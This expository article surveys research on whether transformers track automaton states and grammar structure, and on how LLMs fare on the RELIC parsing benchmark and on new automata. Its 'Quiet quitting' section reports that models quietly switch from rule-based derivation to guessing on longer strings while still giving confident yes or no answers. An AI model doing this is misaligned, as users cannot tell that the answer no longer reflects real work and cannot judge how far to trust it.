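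## Do trained models keep track of the underlying machine's state?

Transformers that answer correctly on familiar strings but fail on longer ones could be working in several ways. To find out which, researchers have looked inside trained models for a record of the machine's state. For the two-state machine, this would be one pattern in the model's internal numbers after an even number of b's and another after an odd number.

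### What a probe can show

A researcher can collect the vectors that a trained model computes for thousands of strings, label each vector with the machine's state at that point in the string, and train a probe to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on new strings, the vectors contain information about the state.

But the probe, rather than the model, may be computing the state. If each vector held only a copy of the symbols read so far, a flexible enough probe could learn to count the b's and get every answer right, even though the model never computed whether the count was even. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, is less able to do this, but it can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Wu, Merrill and colleagues also probed untrained copies of their models for comparison. This helps, but training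 could lead to a cleaner copy of the input in the vectors without leading the model to compute the state.

A model may also compute something and never use it. Researchers test for this by overwriting part of the model's internal activity, a method called activation patching. For example, they can run a model on aaba, which has an odd number of b's, and replace its vector for the second symbol with the one from a run on abba. If the answer changes to "even", the model was using something in that vector.

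### A robot in a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) presents a way to separate what the model computes from what the probe computes. The experiments use Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The paper's version has five operations (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker) and no loops or conditions.

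They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each on five random 8×8 grids. They then trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token in texts that each contained a program's five starting grids, its five final grids and then the program itself. The texts never included a grid from partway through a run.

In each test, the model received a new pair of grids and had to write a program that turned the starting grid into the final one. For the first half of training it succeeded about 10% of the time, and at one point it wrote the same program, nine "pick up a marker" operations, whatever the grids were. Its programs became more varied over the next quarter of training, but accuracy reached only 25% in that period, before rising to 92.4% by the end of training.

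Jin and Rinard trained a probe to predict, from the model's vectors as it wrote each operation, where the robot would be relative to its start, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. They then changed what the operations meant. One version swapped left and right turns. The other gave all five operations new meanings; for example, "move" turned the robot left. They reran the model's programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new positions from the old vectors. If the vectors were only a list of operations, a probe should learn one set of meanings as easily as another.

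| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores combine the accuracies for the three predictions. Every probe did worse on the altered meanings, so the vectors probably contain something about what the operations really do, though it is harder to say how much. The most flexible probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, but it could have partly succeeded by mirroring the robot's real path. The larger drops in the last column may partly reflect a harder task, since four of the five operations turn the robot under those meanings, compared with two in real Karel.

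Jin and Rinard also report that the probes could predict the robot's state before the model had written the operations that would produce it, which they take as a hint that the model represents what it is about to write. The evidence is weak. Two operations ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that the robot's current state wouldn't change scored 75.6%. One operation ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

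They didn't overwrite the model's vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used this information to write its programs. Kenneth Li and colleagues had overwritten vectors in a transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When they edited the board position they had found inside the model, its next moves fitted the edited board.

The Karel result addresses only part of the Java thought experiment. Bender and Koller thought a learner would need special equipment to get meaning from unit tests, but Jin and Rinard's model learned from input-output examples using only next-token prediction. Every program in its training text came with five correct examples in a fixed place, so the experiment doesn't test Bender and Koller's main claim, which was about code with no inputs or outputs at all.

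### Nested structure inside a model

Programming languages also have nested structure, so a model that writes code needs to track more than a single state. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether a transformer records the phrases of a context-free grammar when it sees only the finished strings.

Allen-Zhu and Li designed grammars with seven levels, in which each rule replaces a placeholder with two or three symbols from the next level down. The strings can be hundreds of symbols long, and in the harder grammars they contain only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Many different placeholders can produce the same short stretch of digits, so a reader can't parse a string by looking at one part at a time. They estimate that a person who had the rules would need scratch paper and perhaps half an hour to check one string.

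Models the size of the small GPT-2, with 86 million parameters, were trained to predict the next digit. A linear probe then predicted, for every digit, the placeholder above it at each level. On the hardest grammar, its accuracy was 100% at the lowest level and 86% at the highest level probed. On an untrained model, its accuracy was between 45% and 71%, depending on the level. Versions of GPT-2 with a newer way of encoding position reached about 94% at the highest level.

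This probe could combine vectors from the whole string. A second probe, which used only a digit's own vector and sometimes those of its immediate neighbours, still worked well at the last digit of a phrase. A left-to-right model often can't determine which phrase a digit belongs to until the phrase ends, so the last digit is the earliest place it could reliably store the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing with such grammars, which works out which placeholder could have produced each short stretch of the string and then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. For example, if a rule says A → BC, digits 1 to 4 form a B and digits 5 to 9 form a C, then digits 1 to 9 form an A. If the model stores the B at digit 4 and the C at digit 9, it needs information from digit 4 when it reaches digit 9. Consistent with this, Allen-Zhu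 and Li found that, after subtracting the average effect of distance, the end of a phrase gave extra attention weight to the ends of the phrases nearest to it.

The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers didn't overwrite the stored phrases to see whether the model's predictions changed. They also say it would be nearly impossible to identify which version of the algorithm a model had learned, because there are exponentially many. They chose grammars with neat levels to make the structure easy to find. Still, it is hard to see how a model that only compared new strings with old ones would have acquired this information, since the strings don't show it and the model practically never saw the same one twice.

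*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives an exact construction in which a transformer parses strings in parallel by repeating its layers over an input padded with extra tokens. The construction proves that such parsing is possible, but doesn't show what transformers learn from ordinary training.

### How a model learns the parts of a grammar

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, studied the order in which a model learns a grammar. A subgrammar is roughly everything that one placeholder can generate, such as the arithmetic expressions in a programming language. Let P be the grammar's probabilities for strings and Q the model's. The divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far apart they are, and is zero if they match. If every string consists of a phrase from subgrammar A followed by one from subgrammar B, then

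D(P‖Q) = D_A + D_B

where each term measures the model's error on one phrase, given whatever came before it. The same split applies inside A and B, down to parts that can't be divided further. In experiments, small transformers improved on all the subgrammars at once, whereas children master simple structures before complex ones. Earlier work by Cagnetta and Wyart had found that models learn in separate stages, but their models predicted only the last symbol of each string, and their grammars had no recursion.

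Training on a subgrammar first improved the final result only for models that were tiny compared with the grammar. Even models that performed well had trouble with deep recursion. Schulz and colleagues found that a model treated a subgrammar the same way as the text before it grew longer, but not when that text was very deeply nested, which is rare in the training strings.

*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) addresses what makes this learning possible. As its title suggests, a network can start by learning which symbols tend to occur near each other. The paper cites earlier work showing that tuning a grammar's rules to remove the useful correlations makes large problems virtually impossible to learn. So learning surface statistics and learning a grammar aren't really alternatives here, because the network uses the statistics to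 find the grammar.

### How a model computes a state

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes state tracking as combining a sequence of updates. Problems with any finite set of updates correspond exactly to the regular languages. If the updates can only write fixed values, the problems correspond to the star-free languages. This excludes the language of strings with an even number of b's, because the effect of reading a b depends on the current state.

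Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the shuffling problem with three and five objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on ordinary text and some not, to give the order of the objects after each step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements. They then worked out what probes and patches would show under each of several methods the models might use.

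If a model processed one move per layer, a probe could read the order after five moves by layer 5, and the number of positions it could read would rise steadily with depth. If the model instead combined neighbouring blocks of moves, the number of moves covered would double at each layer. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern and no sign of step-by-step simulation.

Some models combined this method with a heuristic. Three cups have six possible orders, three reachable only by an even number of swaps and three only by an odd number. These models first worked out whether the number of swaps was even, which ruled out half of the orders, and then combined blocks to choose among the rest. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. Models that used the heuristic usually did worse on longer sequences, but both kinds of model were nearly perfect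 up to about the training length and then declined sharply.

These experiments also show why a failed probe proves little. In its middle layers, a model that combines blocks of moves stores what each block does to any starting order, but not yet the objects' current order. A probe for the current order would fail at most positions in those layers, even though the model would later reach the right answer. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they describe are necessary for each method but do not prove that a model uses it.

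A model that writes out its steps does something much closer to running the machine. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write the state after every input symbol, on three problems with 60 states each. Each problem also has 60 possible inputs, which makes 3,600 combinations of state and input, and exactly 60 of these lead to each next state.

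Patching showed that the small networks in the last few layers were mostly responsible for choosing the next state. The last of these networks supplied 72% of the increase in the right state's score. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of its neurons, the units that each produce one number, to a particular next state. Two combinations activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they led to different states. The researchers conclude that the model contains the automaton.

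The model's failures support this. Planting errors in earlier written states barely changed accuracy, but an error in the latest one cut it to 1.7%. A machine that reads its current state from the written text should fail this way. After Zhang and colleagues included such errors in training, accuracy rose to 89.6%, and their probes suggest the model had learned to recover the right state from its internal activity.

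But when they trained a model on sequences of up to 20 symbols, it gave fully correct answers on 99% of 20-symbol sequences, 24% of 24-symbol sequences and no 30-symbol sequences. An LSTM got them all right. Whatever the neurons contain, the model had not learned a procedure it could keep repeating. This may be because it couldn't reliably find the next input symbol, the problem that Zhou and colleagues solved with labels.

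### Do histories that reach the same state lead to the same future?

Li's and Zhang's models also had the advantage of being given the correct state after each step in training. The models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) were trained only on sequences, so they had to learn any states from those.

Vafa and colleagues built their test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which the smallest DFA for a regular language has exactly one state for each group of histories that no continuation can separate. On the two-state machine, abba and aa both end in "even", so any continuation must make both legal or both illegal. Adding bb makes both legal, and adding ab makes both illegal. The strings aa and ab end in different states, so some continuation must separate them. Adding b does, because abb is legal and aab isn't.

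Researchers can test whether a model tracks the machine's state without looking inside the model. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one history but not the other. Vafa and colleagues call the first test compression and the second distinction. Researchers need both, because a model that allowed everything would pass every compression test and fail every distinction test.

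Checking only whether a model's next symbol is legal can be badly misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

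### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A route is a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers on three sets of routes: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. The starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides or were chosen at random. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

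The models appeared to have learned the city's layout. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they gave for new pairs of points were valid, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from a model's vectors.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
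|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Distinction recall is the share of separating continuations that the model got right. The models trained on shortest routes did badly on both new tests. The model trained on random walks separated different states perfectly, but for half the states it allowed different continuations depending on the route taken to reach them.

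Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that best fit each model's routes. These maps had streets with impossible directions and streets that passed over others. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, and drew a map from the result. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's strange map.

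They also tested how the models handle detours, such as those caused by road closures. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and let the model continue. With a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the model trained on the shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. But the model trained on random walks still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

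The model trained on random walks failed the compression test for half the states but still handled detours well, probably because its training included all sorts of wandering routes. So an inconsistent map doesn't necessarily make a model fragile. The other models had seen only efficient routes, so their training had hardly prepared them for detours.

The importance of training data is clearer in Othello. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0% on the compression test, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 98%, although both did well on the next-move and probe tests. After detours, the model trained on generated games still played nearly perfect games, while the other soon made illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% on compression.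 This is weak evidence about current systems, which are much stronger, but it shows how much the two scores can differ.

### How a readable state can fail the test

The taxi models' vectors usually contained the right intersection, yet the models treated equivalent histories differently, possibly because the vectors also contain other information. A vector can encode both the taxi's current corner and the fact that it came from the south, and the model's next prediction can depend on both. A probe for the corner would still succeed because it ignores everything else. Similarly, a model trained on strings with an even number of b's might store the exact count. A probe could convert that count to "even" or "odd", while the model looked up its answer in an incomplete table, as Liu and colleagues' models seem to have done.

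The scores also measure different things. A probe gets credit for each position it reads correctly, while the compression test requires entire continuations to match. If a model treats two equivalent histories alike at 98% of turns, and its lapses are independent, the chance that it treats them alike for 35 turns in a row is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, and 50% when they checked longer continuations. In their test, a pair of histories fails if even one sampled continuation of one history contains a turn that the model gives less than a 1% chance after the other.

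*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether a model relies on the state when it learns something new. The researchers fine-tuned a trained model on a small set of examples whose labels depended only on the state, then checked how it labelled other inputs. For the two-state machine, the labels might be 1 for strings that leave the machine in "even" and 0 for strings that leave it in "odd". A model that organises strings by state should then give abba and aa the same label. Vafa and colleagues point out that it may be possible to read several ways of dividing inputs into states from the same vectors, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the model uses.

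One of their models predicted the orbits of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which solar systems they used. Othello models tended to give the same label to different boards that had the same legal next moves. Training on next moves rewards a model for working out which moves are legal, and the difference between two boards with the same legal moves can have no effect on that until several moves later.

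## Can large language models parse with a grammar they are given?

The small transformers discussed so far had to work out a language's rules from example strings. With a large language model, one can instead put the grammar in the prompt, add a string and ask whether the grammar generates it. The model then only has to apply the rules, but applying a context-free grammar takes more work than it might seem, as the standard method shows.

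### Filling in a table

The CYK algorithm, named after John Cocke, Daniel Younger and Tadao Kasami, dates from the 1960s. It accepts only grammars in Chomsky normal form, in which every rule turns a placeholder into either two placeholders or a single symbol. The language aⁿbⁿ has a grammar of this kind:

```
S → A T
S → A B
T → S B
A → a
B → b
```

A string is legal if S can generate it. T generates a legal string with an extra b at the end, such as abb.

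As Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026) explain in *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, the algorithm is a form of dynamic programming, the method that Allen-Zhu and Li compared with what their models do. It fills in a table that lists, for each stretch of the string, every placeholder that can generate it. For each stretch longer than one symbol it tries every way of cutting the stretch in two. On aabb, the table comes out like this:

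| Stretch | Position | Ways to cut it | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | – | A |
| a | 2 | – | A |
| b | 3 | – | B |
| b | 4 | – | B |
| aa | 1–2 | a + a | none |
| ab | 2–3 | a + b | S, by S → A B |
| bb | 3–4 | b + b | none |
| aab | 1–3 | a + ab, aa + b | none |
| abb | 2–4 | a + bb, ab + b | T, by T → S B |
| aabb | 1–4 | a + abb, aa + bb, aab + b | S, by S → A T |

S appears in the last row, so aabb is legal. The cuts that worked also give the derivation, in which S becomes A T, T becomes S B, and the inner S becomes A B.

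A stretch of k symbols can be cut in k − 1 places. Over all the stretches in a string of n symbols, that adds up to (n³ − n)/6 cuts, and the algorithm may have to compare each one with every rule that produces two placeholders. That makes 10 checks per rule for aabb and 20,825 for a string of 50 symbols. With 500 such rules, the longer string can take over ten million checks. A careful person would skip cuts that leave an empty cell on one side, but this removes only four of the ten cuts in aabb.

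Parsing with a given grammar is easy for a computer. Vo, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers*, implemented the algorithm in only 143 lines of code. A language model that can run code could write a similar program and report its output. To test whether the model itself can apply a grammar, experimenters have to make it work in text, without running code.

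### The RELIC test

Petty and colleagues tested eight models this way in a benchmark called RELIC. They generated about 1,000 random grammars in Chomsky normal form. The numbers of symbols, placeholders, rules producing two placeholders and rules producing a symbol were each below 500. After removing useless rules, they kept the set of 200 grammars across which these four numbers were least correlated, to tell which one made a grammar hard.

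The models can't have memorised the answers. Petty and colleagues prove that there are at least 2¹⁰⁸⁰ possible grammars with just ten placeholders and ten symbols.

For each grammar in RELIC, Petty and colleagues tried to generate ten legal strings of every length up to 50, choosing at random among the available rules at each step. They made illegal strings by drawing symbols at random and discarding any string the grammar could generate. Illegal strings made this way are the easy kind. Butoi and colleagues found that transformers did worst on illegal strings one or two edits away from a legal one. RELIC's code can generate these too, but Petty and colleagues left them out because the models were already doing badly.

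The prompt described the task, listed the rules and asked for a yes or no, and the model could reason freely before answering. The prompt included no examples of legal strings, because a model might have used them to tell legal from illegal strings without applying the rules. The researchers tested the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025. The scores below weight legal and illegal strings equally, so a model that always answers no scores 50%.

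| Model | Developer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning model) | OpenAI | 70.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | OpenAI | 59.2% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | OpenAI | 54.1% |
| gpt-4.1 | OpenAI | 53.9% |
| gemma-3-1b | Google | 48.8% |
| gemma-3-4b | Google | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | DeepSeek | 47.9% |

Only the top three are clearly better than guessing. gpt-4.1 did worse than its smaller version, gpt-4.1-mini, because it labeled most strings illegal whatever their length, and so wrongly rejected many legal ones. The two smaller versions labeled more strings legal as the strings got longer, and at 50 symbols they labeled almost all of them legal.

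### Larger grammars and longer strings

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but their accuracy dropped roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules that produce two placeholders. With nearly 500 such rules, every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also fell quickly as strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. Apart from gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini, which had their own bias, the models mostly did poorly on the same grammars and strings.

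The largest RELIC grammars seem to be closer in size to those of common programming languages than Petty and colleagues say. They describe even their largest grammars as orders of magnitude smaller, but a RELIC grammar can have nearly 1,000 rules, while the grammars that Vo and colleagues used have 405 for C, 762 for C++ and 1,835 for Java. Converting the real grammars to Chomsky normal form would add rules, but is unlikely to make C's grammar a hundred times larger. Real languages are probably easier to parse because their designers often keep the grammar simple so that a parser can read a program once from left to right. A random grammar also lacks keywords and brackets to mark where a phrase begins.

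Petty and colleagues also trained the two Gemma models on 100 of the grammars, giving them the correct yes or no for each string. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points, and accuracy on held-out examples didn't change significantly. The researchers conclude that these models weren't failing just because they had misunderstood the prompt.

That seems right, but the result is weak evidence about whether training could teach a model to parse. The training examples contained only answers, so the models had to learn to judge a string against a grammar without writing any intermediate steps. The theorems about fixed depth restrict transformers that answer immediately, and the small transformers that learned to track a state usually did so after training on complete written steps. Petty and colleagues suggest trying full derivations next.

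### Quiet quitting

A model can in principle write out enough reasoning steps for this task, but the number of steps needed grows with both the number of rules and the length of the string. Even by RELIC's lower estimate, in which the number of steps grows as ℓ^1.7 for a string of length ℓ, going from 10 symbols to 50 should multiply the steps by about 15.

Instead, the models wrote more as strings grew from one symbol to a handful, but their output peaked at around a tenth of the maximum each model was allowed and then declined. The Decoder, a technology news site that covered the first version of the study, put the peak at strings of 6 symbols for gpt-4.1-mini and 12 for o3.

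Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning of the three gpt-4.1 models. An answer counted as rule-based if it gave a full derivation or rigorously ruled one out, and as heuristic if it argued only that the string looked likely or unlikely to fit the grammar. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' own on 83% of the 62 answers they had sorted by hand. The share of rule-based answers peaked on very short strings and then fell, starting at about the length where the models began to write less. The researchers call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no can't tell that the model has switched from deriving to guessing.

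In one success, gpt-4.1-mini determined that the grammar it was given generates the string t30 t24 t24 t23 t4. The grammar included the rule S → NT5 NT2, where the names beginning with NT are placeholders. The model listed the four places to cut the string, then showed that NT5 generates the first four symbols by using the rule NT5 → NT0 NT5 three times and turning the last NT5 into t23. Finally, it checked that NT2 generates t4. This is the reasoning behind the CYK table, except that it works from the top down and stops when it finds a derivation.

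The DeepSeek model failed in several ways. In one case, it found that a long string could begin with the rule S → NT97 NT1, where NT97 generates the first symbol. It then rejected the string because one rule turns NT1 into t1 and the second symbol was not t1, although NT1 had other possible expansions. In another, it correctly rejected the string, but its reason was that the string lacked t27, a symbol that isn't in the grammar.

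It also accepted the one-symbol string t136. In RELIC's grammars, S always turns into two placeholders, so no one-symbol string is legal, and the first line of the grammar is enough to see this.

### No grasp of the grammar, or too little work?

The models apply the rule to short strings but judge longer ones by how they look, which is what people mean by pattern matching. A sceptic could take this as evidence that they never had the rule, but pattern matching alone can't explain gpt-4.1-mini's derivation, since the model had no familiar strings to compare. The models also state a valid general method that works for strings of any length.

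Linzen, one of the researchers, takes the milder view. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the result "doesn't mean LLMs don't reason", only that their ability to do so is limited and needs improving. On this view, the models can parse but stop too early. The token counts support this, since the models had about nine-tenths of their allowance left.

The evidence about o3 and o4-mini is less certain because OpenAI hides their reasoning. Petty and colleagues infer from the token counts that these models also switched to guessing, since any method that works for every grammar would have needed more tokens on longer strings, and they used fewer. The drop in tokens rules out a general method but not a valid shortcut, because the estimated step counts are for the hardest cases and a random string can sometimes be rejected at once, for example if no legal string can start with its first symbol.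 But o3's accuracy was also falling, so whatever it did on the longer strings often gave the wrong answer.

It is also unclear whether more work would have helped. A model that makes occasional mistakes may do worse the longer it continues, and a long derivation can take thousands of steps. Making a model fill in the whole parsing table would test this, because the model could not guess instead.

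Zanzotto and colleagues tested something close to this. They used a grammar with only five rules that produce two placeholders, showed each model a few completed tables, and asked it to fill in the table for new strings of 5 to 8 symbols. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small model, got 94% of the entries it wrote correct, but it wrote only 59% of the entries in the correct table. Gemma-27B got 26% of its entries correct and wrote 36% of those in the correct table.

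The omissions could mean that gpt-oss-20B did too little work, but a single slip can also produce this pattern. The table for aabb has seven entries. If a model misses the S for ab, it will also miss the T for abb and the S for the whole string, because each depends on the one before. It would then have only four of the seven entries (57%), all correct, and would reject a legal string. The score alone therefore can't distinguish an early slip from a lack of effort or understanding.

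Zanzotto and colleagues also trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 3,000 strings with complete tables, which is closer to what Petty and colleagues recommend. This didn't work either. Qwen3-8B produced 0.4% of the correct entries on strings of 5 to 8 symbols and 22% on the full test set, which included longer strings. An algorithm wouldn't do better on longer strings than on shorter ones, and the researchers think the models had memorised how the tables start for strings with certain beginnings. The sceptic's description fits these models well because they learned the task from examples. It fits gpt-4.1-mini much less well, since that model had been exposed to text about parsing and was working from the rules it was given.

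The models may also have succeeded by using parsing methods they learned in training, since all of them will have trained on some textbooks or lecture notes that explain how to parse with a context-free grammar. Petty and colleagues accept that a good score would show only that a model can apply a known method to a new grammar, not that it can invent one. But applying a known method still involves following the grammar's rules. A student who learned the CYK algorithm in a lecture would be following the rules of a grammar nobody has seen before if they used the algorithm to parse its strings correctly.

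### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published RELIC scores for the reasoning models of 2026, which are much stronger than o3. The journal version that Petty and colleagues published in July 2026 covers the same eight models. But several newer experiments also put an unfamiliar grammar in the prompt.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) asked models to translate between two invented languages. Each rule of the grammar has two halves, one for each language, so the same derivation yields a sentence and its translation. For example, the sentence "sirlob rofxew livhuj" consists of a subject, a verb and an object. The grammar reverses their order in the second language and supplies a new word for each, so the correct translation is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". To translate correctly, a model has to find the structure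 of the sentence as well as look up the words.

GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules. Changing the word order of the second language made almost no difference. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. This suggests that the model handled the structure fairly well but struggled to find the right entry in a long list, especially since most of the extra rules in the larger grammars seem to be vocabulary. In RELIC the difficulty came from rules that combine placeholders, so accuracy may have fallen for a different reason there.

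GPT-5 also did much worse when the second language used Hebrew letters, and it got no translations right when the letters had vowel marks. The rules were no harder in that condition. A model that only followed the rules should have done about as well in any alphabet, so GPT-5's success here did depend on how familiar its output looked.

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, tested something closer to programming. They invented small languages for steering a robot, with loops and conditions nested up to ten levels deep, and replaced keywords such as "loop" with meaningless strings such as "v_xkqm". In their first task, the model had to say whether a program was legal. Some of the illegal programs had mismatched brackets or misplaced blocks, so they were closer to being legal than RELIC's random strings. Guessing would score about 50%.

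| Model | Judged correctly whether a program was legal | Wrote a legal program from nested instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0% | 0.5% |

Several of these models were much better than the models in RELIC at judging strings against unfamiliar grammars, though the grammars here were also far smaller. Writing a legal program was harder than judging whether one was legal, but when the instructions gave only the robot's final position, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a legal program every time, probably because it could choose a simple one.

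Li and colleagues also tested Mimo-V2-flash at different nesting depths. The model wrote legal programs 42% of the time at two levels, 21.5% at ten and 10% at twenty. Without written reasoning, it succeeded only 9.5% of the time even at two levels, so most of its ability to follow the grammar came from that reasoning.

They conclude that models rely on the meaning of familiar keywords instead of following the grammar. Their evidence is thin. Restoring the ordinary keywords raised Mimo-V2-flash's share of legal programs from 21.5% to 24.5%. If they used 200 programs for each condition, as in the main test, the difference is six programs, which could easily be chance.

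In April 2026, Dong and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped sharply on grammars beyond the context-free class, even for the best models they tested, including o3.

Developers can also train models on this skill directly. *Reasoning Core* (2025) is a program that generates random grammars and strings without limit and checks the answers automatically. One task asks whether a string has one derivation, several or none. Another asks for the full derivation, so that for "det noun verb" a model might have to answer (S (NP det (Noun noun)) (VP verb)). A bias towards yes or no, which gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions showed on RELIC, can't produce a correct derivation.

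## Do large language models cope with automata they have not seen before?

Petty and colleagues tested models on random grammars so that the answers couldn't have appeared in the training data. Many other tests of formal languages use textbook exercises whose solutions are widely available online, so a model may have memorized them.

The memorisation hypothesis holds that models succeed on automata problems mostly by reproducing what they have seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation strictly, as retrieving a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which typically works only if the problem's wording changes little. Other researchers also count recalling the solution to a similar problem and adapting it. A model that solves a truly new problem can't be memorising in the strict sense. The looser sense is harder to test, because students are also taught to adapt known constructions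 to new languages.

The usual test compares a model's scores on familiar and new problems. A lower score on the new problems is evidence of memorisation only if the two sets are otherwise equally hard.

### Rare ciphers and altered rules

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares common and rare versions of simple tasks. GPT-4 decoded a sentence in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12 places, it wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The procedure is the same in both cases, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

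*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. Models had to add in base 9, run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model had understood the new rule, the researchers also asked an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, though mostly better than guessing. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

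But the kinds of problem that were harder for GPT-4 under the ordinary rules were also harder under the altered ones, so it was probably using some of the same reasoning for both. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They tried to keep the altered tasks as hard as the originals, but admitted that this isn't always possible, since base 11, for example, has an extra digit.

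Reasoning models have reduced these effects but not eliminated them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up to McCoy's study, found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. Smaller models are more affected. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changes the rules of arithmetic and gives examples of the new rules, Qwen2.5 32B still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two small models trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when a problem's rules contradicted what they had learned.

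Matching the difficulty of familiar and novel tests remains a problem. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some studies compare an invented dataset with a different real one, so a gap in results could come from the novelty or from other differences between the datasets. It avoids this problem by filling the same template with real or fictitious details, which keeps the structure of the documents and questions fixed.

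### New automata to build

In a study published in July 2026, Shelat and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the fast reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 on automata. All three models answered all 50 factual questions correctly. The models then had to build DFAs for 90 languages whose solutions the researchers had found online, and for 180 new languages that the researchers couldn't find in search results, textbooks or public code. A program compared each answer with the target language on every string of up to six symbols and on 2,000 random strings of up to 15 symbols, and at least two people checked each answer by hand.

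| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, answer only | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, answer only | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New, "chain of thought" | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| New, "chain of thought" with a worked example | 19.3% | 55.9% | 28.1% |
| New, four prompts, three naming a construction method | 24.1% | timed out | 54.0% |

Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on these tasks mainly reflects memorisation. Every model scored much lower on new problems than on published ones, but Grok still built correct automata for over half of the new languages, which rules out memorisation as the only explanation. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 90 or 180, so the paper presumably leaves some problems out or averages over several attempts.

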